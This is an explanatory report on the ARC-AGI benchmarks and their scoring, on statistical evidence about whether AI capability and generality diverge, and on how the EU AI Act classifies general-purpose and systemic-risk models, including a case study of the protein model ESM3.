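Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a very simple task, the rule might be to colour in every closed outline. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can touch, or that one shape can be inside another.

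The test remained difficult for AI systems for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the top score reached 53.5%, with systems that kept training on each task's examples during the test, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Models that reason at length before answering then made rapid progress. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose rules take several steps to work out. It tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people, who needed about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 that model had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

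The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The private tasks would then resemble ones the model had trained on, though their details would be new. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was tested, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses this code for its colours, but the prompt contained neither the code nor any mention of ARC.

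ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what winning means, and apply what it has learned to harder levels. The designers banned letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. To check that the games differed from one another, they tested whether one program could solve two games while being much shorter than two separate programs. Twenty-five of the games are public, for demonstration. The other 110 are private and harder, and the foundation uses 55 of them, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

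### How people did

To calibrate the games, the foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person got one attempt per game, without instructions. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people finished every level.

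This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person can solve them all. The solve counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts (42%) at the public games, which are the easy ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two out of twelve finished another.

The selection of tasks also favoured people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for such tasks will find a gap between people and machines even if the two are equally capable overall. The gap can still show what machines lack, but its size depends partly on how the tasks were chosen.

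### Counting moves

A player who tries every key in every position may eventually finish a game without understanding much. ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses a score called relative human action efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, its score for that level is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for finding an unusual shortcut. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completed. The final result is the average over all games.

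In a five-level game, an AI that completes every level in twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%. An AI that matches the baseline on the first two levels but never completes the third scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%. The scores are similar even though the first AI finished the game and the second got stuck early, so it helps to see the number of levels completed alongside the score.

Moves are a reasonable stand-in for Chollet's "experience", because each one gives the player a little more information about the game. But a model loses no points for reasoning for an hour between moves, or for using what it learned in training.

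### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The human baseline at that time was the second-best player. In April the foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap from 1 to 1.15, which put Opus 4.6 in the lead with 0.50%. The table shows later models' results on the semi-private games.

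| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores in the first column aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. The foundation didn't retest six earlier models with it, because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt might have raised their scores a little, but it could hardly account for a rise from below 1% to 62.7%.

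ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were and which moves to make in what order. Once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it now generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

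Astra was expensive. Its run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses.

Scores have little room left to rise, although outside developers are still reporting results. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't generally release the private games to outsiders. A perfect score on the public games proves nothing by itself, because the foundation has published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. The foundation will announce the results of its 2026 competition, which uses the most closely guarded games, on 4 December.

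### Does the harness belong to the system?

Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness, where a model chooses which notes to carry forward and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which preserves that reasoning and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. Memory evidently affected the score more than reasoning effort did.

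In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

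In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, provided testers report them and their cost.

The foundation's early trials support that distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained a lot of human insight into particular games. Keeping a model's reasoning from one move to the next adds no such insight and would help with almost any long task.

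The adapter score is therefore more relevant to whether a product can learn something new. Human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap they didn't. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a common mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses.

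### What a game can show about a job

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have a tightly bounded scope, fixed rules and definite goals. ARC-AGI-3 games also involve no language or other people, and human testers had at most 30 minutes for each one. By contrast, a new employee at an accounting firm learns partly by asking colleagues and reading old files, and she has to guess what her manager would consider good work. She gets no automatic signal when she has completed a task. She can't undo some of her mistakes, and she has to remember what she learned months earlier.

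These omissions are largely deliberate. Leaving out language and culture lets the designers be fairly confident that a player isn't relying on knowledge from elsewhere. But people learn most jobs by building on what they already know, so a test that excludes prior knowledge also excludes much of the learning that an employer would want to predict. Low scores were hard to interpret for the same reason. One model scored 7.8% even though it had just solved an open problem in mathematics and was clearly useful for some work.

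The games may test perception as well as learning. People see a picture, while a model typically receives the same frame as a grid of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% with the Duke harness while reading the same numbers. That reply is incomplete because the harness let the model run its own code on earlier frames, and the code may have handled some of the perception.

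ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn these games doesn't meet that definition, but one that can has been tested on only a small sample of skills, all of the same general type. The foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra nearly got one and others were claiming that the model was AGI. It describes the series as a way to find the remaining gap between AI and people, so it retires each version once models catch up. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

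### Has the model practised?

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a model makes during the test, so preparing a model for the format beforehand partly defeats the test's purpose. In Chollet's terms, a developer who trains a model on thousands of similar games increases its priors and makes the test games less unfamiliar. The same score should then count for less, but nobody outside the developer can say how much less without knowing the training data. The foundation tries to discount scores from models prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it has no sure way of identifying them.

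Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and it scored about twenty times as high as Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results on Witness, a newer test of interactive puzzle games that its maker, Guanghan Ning, keeps private. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and another company's Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

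Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Such practice could still help with unfamiliar work if it taught the model to experiment, notice surprises and abandon bad guesses. Better results on tests that look nothing like ARC would be evidence of this, but the smaller gain on Witness suggests that these habits don't transfer very well.

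*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests two ways to get more information from the existing tasks. An evaluator can make a controlled change to a task and test whether the model's solution carries over, or check during a game whether the model revises its conclusions when the evidence changes. Both checks could reveal that a model has learned the task format but not how to learn.

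Ordinary new games offer another test, because a model can't have trained on a game that didn't exist yet. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and players have been writing advice about the original for years. The fair comparison would be with a person who had read all of that advice but never played either game.

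## Do capability and generality come apart in current AI systems?

Capability, breadth and general competence are separate concepts, but they might still rise together in every system that companies build. One hypothesis is that AI models improve along a single main dimension, so a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at law, biology and planning a trip. A rival hypothesis is that each ability advances separately, because developers have to work on each one. When researchers compare many models' scores on many tests, a single dimension fits the scores surprisingly well, but individual models still fail at tasks that most people find easy.

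### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman observed in 1904. Psychologists call this pattern the **positive manifold**, meaning that every pair of tests has a positive correlation. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.)

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found the same pattern in AI. They took scores on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and had 591 models left after discarding near-copies. The table gives the correlations between four of the tests. In the test on everyday scenes, the model picks the event most likely to come next.

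| | Everyday scenes | Arithmetic problems | European history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | | | |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.58 | 1 | | |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 | |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |

The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. Part of the difference probably comes from test length. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions, which makes its score less affected by luck. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63.

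Factor analysis, the method behind the CHC list of human abilities, looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for such a table. If there is only one factor, and every test's scores have the same spread, then

score on test *j* = λ_j × factor + remainder_j

The loading λ_j measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder is what is specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The average of the squared loadings is the share of the variance that the factor explains.

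Many studies of AI use a closely related method called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. For the four tests in the table, the first sum captures 82% of the variation. It would capture 25% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

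### How much does one dimension explain?

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), identified three factors in the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. Together these explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all abilities improve together. But 29 models are few for 27 tasks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the three-factor model fits the data less well than social scientists normally accept.

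Ilić and Gignac, with far more models, found a strong general factor that explained 66% of the variance (some later papers quote 85%). One factor alone fitted poorly, so they added a smaller one for knowledge and reading. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%.

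These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the shared variation among several correlated factors, while principal component analysis assigns as much variation as possible to the first component. The studies also used different data. *ADELE technical blog*, a companion to the rating scales by Zhou and colleagues, attributes the disagreement to data that don't meet the preconditions for factor analysis, which include a sufficiently diverse set of tests.

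Results for newer models are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 23% of the possible scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In groups of models that had all taken the same tests, the first component captured 78% to 90% of the variation. However, these groups were small. One had 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five components are always enough to capture all the variation among six models, however many tests they take.

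Predicting hidden scores is a more convincing check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores, estimated them from the rest, and got the most accurate estimates by assuming two dimensions. Models may still have more than two independent abilities, because three-quarters of the scores were missing, and that may have left too little data to identify a third.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
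|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, complete groups | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% by the first component |

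### General capability plus "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left after removing the general dimension. It uses the data behind Epoch's capabilities index, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured only about half the variance, less than in the other studies, but it gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component, the "Claudiness" of the title, was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

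The analysis also describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want models that do everything.

Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic work, and its models became very good at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. This pattern, called Claudiness, is slight evidence for the contingent world, in which developers can improve some abilities without improving others equally. If there were only one ability to improve, Anthropic's models should have led in mathematics too.

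Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar with a larger collection of tests. Four of the five highest models on their second dimension were Claude models, but the dimension itself was different. It had coding and tests with very long documents at Claude's end, and competition mathematics and agentic web search at the other. Claude models do seem to have a distinctive profile, but its description depends on which tests are analyzed. The profile is also changing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better on software engineering than their general score would predict. On mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general score, a smaller gap than earlier models had.

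### A population can have a general factor when no model is general

A general factor describes a population of models, not any single model, so it can be strong even when every model has the same gap. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on arithmetic, and 1, 2 and 3 on remembering last week's conversations. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variance, even though all three models can barely remember those conversations.

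A test that every model fails adds nothing to an analysis of how models differ, because the scores don't vary. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so an analysis of the differences between those two models would miss this shared weakness. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes the general point that a set of benchmarks can reveal only the abilities that it tests and on which the models differ. Such an analysis can also miss general ability. A thousand copies of a model that did very well on every test would produce no general factor, because they would all have the same scores.

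Ilić and Gignac distinguish AGI from a general factor of ability. Most people use "AGI" to mean a level of ability, usually the human level, whereas the general factor in people appears among the less able as well as the more able. A population of weak chatbots can therefore have a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac also declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they did not test spatial ability.

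### What else could produce the factor?

Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though having bigger feet doesn't improve a child's vocabulary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) draws on a similar distinction in psychology between a statistical pattern in test scores and a single capacity that causes it.

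Release date could make AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, as age can for people's test scores. Developers improve many abilities every year, so a model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, whether or not those abilities have anything in common. Krakauer tested this with 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. The first component captured 90% of the variation in scores. It still captured 77% after he removed the part of each score that release date predicted, so release date explains only part of the correlation.

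Removing the effect of time doesn't remove the effect of scale, since companies release large and small models in the same month. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the general component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training (R² above 0.9). More training computation seems to improve all abilities together. That could be because it strengthens one shared ability, or because it improves many separate ones at once.

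Training data may have the same effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain history, medicine and computer code. A model that learns more from this text will improve at all three.

The choice of tests also affects how strongly scores correlate. Three of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used, on ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test counted three times. Developers also compete on the same well-known benchmarks and deliberately raise those scores together. But near-duplicate tests can't fully explain the correlations. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds in its collection, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests. It warns that a wide range of release dates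 inflates such figures.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is now weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. But the more recent group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

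He also reports that after he subtracts the general component from the five-benchmark data, the remaining scores are mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation underneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself would produce most of this negative correlation. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a higher score on one test has to be offset by lower scores on others. Five sets of numbers with equal spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

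### Hard tasks solved, easy tasks failed

Studies of individual failures offer more direct evidence that AI systems can do impressive things and still fail at tasks that look no harder. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is usually credited with the term for this pattern, "jagged intelligence".

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured this unevenness. METR had measured time horizons mostly on software tasks, so it took nine existing benchmarks from other fields and estimated how long each task would take a person. In mathematics contests, science questions and programming, the best models of early 2025 had 50% time horizons ranging from 50 minutes to more than three hours. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screens and web pages, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about a minute or two.

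These are rough estimates. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall score, and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The gap may also reflect poor mouse control more than misunderstanding of the tasks. In OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate clicks. Even people complete only about 73% of OSWorld tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Systems of the same period could find a fact within minutes in a text that would take a person days to read.

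The contrast is starker in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 problems of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions in a picture or the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 10.6% and failed every problem in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it does very well on tests of reasoning and coding. The models mostly solved different problems from one another, and with scores this low, some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

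A model's jagged performance across tasks is hardest to deal with at work when users can't see where it is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Whether a firm benefits from AI depends on whether its staff can tell these tasks apart, so a model with high average performance can still be hard to use well.

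One possible cause of uneven competence is that training rewards a model only for the parts of a skill that its task requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied this in small neural networks, where researchers can check every intermediate step. The networks were trained on a task that depended on a simpler calculation. They learned the part of the calculation that the task required, while the rest became harder to detect inside them. Their average error was more than thirty times smaller than the researchers' target, but they still failed on specially constructed inputs. The result may not carry over to commercial language models, but it shows that a model can have an excellent average score and still have an incomplete skill.

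*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes a reason why capability and generality may diverge in large models. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The paper hypothesizes that this later stage supplies only some of the mental functions that people rely on in work with many steps. If so, a model could handle each step well and still fail at the task as a whole.

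### Are the gaps closing?

Some gaps have closed within months, such as the one on ARC-AGI-3's games. But in METR's comparison, computer use was improving only about as fast as mathematics and programming. Equal growth rates keep the ratio between two horizons constant. If one is 100 minutes, the other is 2 minutes, and both double every four months, then a year later they will be 800 minutes and 16 minutes, still a factor of 50 apart. At that rate, the weaker domain will reach the stronger one's current level in less than two years, so METR describes computer use as about two years behind. METR's figures end in mid-2025, before the release of most models now in use.

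Self-driving was falling further behind. METR used a different method to estimate that the length of successful driving by Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. If programming horizons double every four months, the ratio of programming to driving horizons grows about fivefold each year. METR had few other domains with short horizons to study, and none that represents nursing or management well, so nobody knows how typical self-driving is. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

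Whether capability and generality diverge can depend on how one measures the unevenness of a system's scores, even on a fixed list of domains. Of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-4 scored zero in four and GPT-5 in only one, so by that count the profile became much more even. But the gap between the best and worst domains grew from 8 points to 10, because the best score rose to full marks while memory storage stayed at zero.

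New tests can also give a misleading impression of the trend, because researchers often look for tasks that machines can't do, as ARC's designers did. New tests will therefore keep showing large gaps between people and machines, even if the number of tasks that only people can do is shrinking.

### What a single index can stand in for

A general index is a good guide to how all-purpose language models rank on the usual kinds of benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can predict a model's other published scores from its scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, with a median error of about four points. A developer who wants a rough idea of how a new version will do on forty tests could save a lot of money by running only five. But half of the predictions miss by more than four points, and the developer may especially need to know about an unexpectedly low score.

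A high rank doesn't show that a model is competent by human standards. GPT-5.5 was among the five highest models on the general dimension that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found, and it was the best of the six models on the vision problems. A reader could have guessed from its general score that it would do better than most of the others on these problems, but not that it would fail nine in ten of them, even though people find them easy.

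An index for one domain is more useful than a general one for choosing a model for a particular job. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160. These scores can't show which domain is advancing faster, because Epoch scales each domain to match the general index. They also can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

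The general index may be no help with systems outside the usual population, such as AlphaFold or a narrow virology system, so regulators who looked only at the index could overlook a dangerous specialist system.

The index is also weak evidence of general competence, because developers know the popular benchmarks and can prepare for them. Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that they can't have practised and checking whether the general dimension predicts their scores. If it did, that would favour the "deep" explanation. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Tests on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention, so published tests may make the general dimension look less useful than it is.

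## How do laws and contracts use the two ideas?

A law or contract needs a definition that can be used to decide whether a particular system qualifies, and many definitions of advanced AI can't be used that way. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses generality and capability as separate tests. A model that is general enough counts as "general-purpose", and its developer has extra duties if the model is also capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Microsoft and OpenAI instead made part of their partnership depend on the single term "AGI".

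### The EU's test of generality

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The second phrase describes breadth, but the Act doesn't list the tasks or specify how well a model must perform them. It also doesn't define "significant generality", so a lawyer could read the phrase as another name for breadth or as a requirement for general competence. A recital in the Act's preamble gives a simpler test, under which models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data by predicting parts of it.

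The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, and it didn't think the Act should cover such models.

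The test has exceptions in both directions, as the Commission's own examples show.

| Model | Training operations | Meets the rough test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of internet text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription only | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Songs from written prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
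| Chess or video games only | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather modelling only | 10^24 | No | No |

Five of these models used the same amount of computation, but only one of them is general-purpose. Somebody still has to judge whether a model's tasks are varied enough, which again depends on how finely the tasks are divided. The Commission says that image generators can count as general-purpose because they produce a wide range of pictures. But it treats generating songs as one narrow set of tasks, even though the songs can include lullabies, jingles and protest songs.

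The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also calls computation an imperfect proxy and says it may use benchmarks in future.

### The EU's test of capability

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the first test. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

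A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and comply with the extra duties in the meantime. It can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve. This keeps the class small, but a model can drop out of it without becoming any safer. If developers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a model as dangerous as today's could fall below the computing threshold of 10^25, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

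Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to update the thresholds when technical progress makes it necessary. The 10^25 figure has not changed so far. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments, still contains both routes into the class and the same presumption.

### A biological model that may be too narrow

The two tests apply in order, so a model that isn't general-purpose can't be classed as having systemic risk, however capable it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that may fall outside the rules for this reason.

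ESM3 designs proteins. It represents a protein's sequence of building blocks, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. A researcher can specify any part of this, such as a piece of the protein and the function she wants, and ESM3 fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. The Act's preamble mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and its criteria for designating models mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3's developer should have the duties the Act places on developers of models with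 systemic risk.

Their evidence about the danger is limited. They based the ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgment, without experiments. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

They conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully cover ESM3 at present. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their shapes and identify their functions, but all of its tasks concern proteins. The Act doesn't specify whether variety within one domain is enough for "significant generality". The Commission's guidelines suggest it isn't, because their rough test requires language or pictures, and their examples of narrow models include models of "physical systems".

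The smallest version probably fails the computing test too. Qureshi and colleagues say that its training took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, on 771 billion tokens (small units of data). A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for this version. Reaching the higher figure would have required running the whole dataset through the model about 165 times. The figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the developer's own service, with safety filters. The smallest version, which anyone can download, is therefore well below even 10^23.

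Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act.
- It could revise its guidelines to include models that do many different tasks within one domain.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls, which don't currently list biological AI models.

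They prefer the first two together, because an amendment would take a long time. But a test of generality within one domain would be hard to confine to biology. A weather model that forecasts rain, storms, heatwaves and air quality also does many things within its domain, and few people would want to call it general-purpose. The amendment would be slower but would fit the problem better. ESM3 worries people because of what it can do with proteins, and it would be just as worrying if it could do nothing else.

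### Testing models instead of counting operations

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published two outside studies that propose replacing computing thresholds with tests of the models. Neither represents the Commission's position.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of generality. The evaluator first decides which model to test and which tools it may use, then rules it out if it can't take instructions for flexible tasks. Otherwise, the model answers questions in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Using the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, the evaluator finds the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time in each domain, then averages these levels or counts how many domains reach a required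 level.

Burden and colleagues leave it to the authorities to set the required level, but show how much the choice matters. The table applies three possible thresholds to some of their average scores.

| Model | Average | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
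| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

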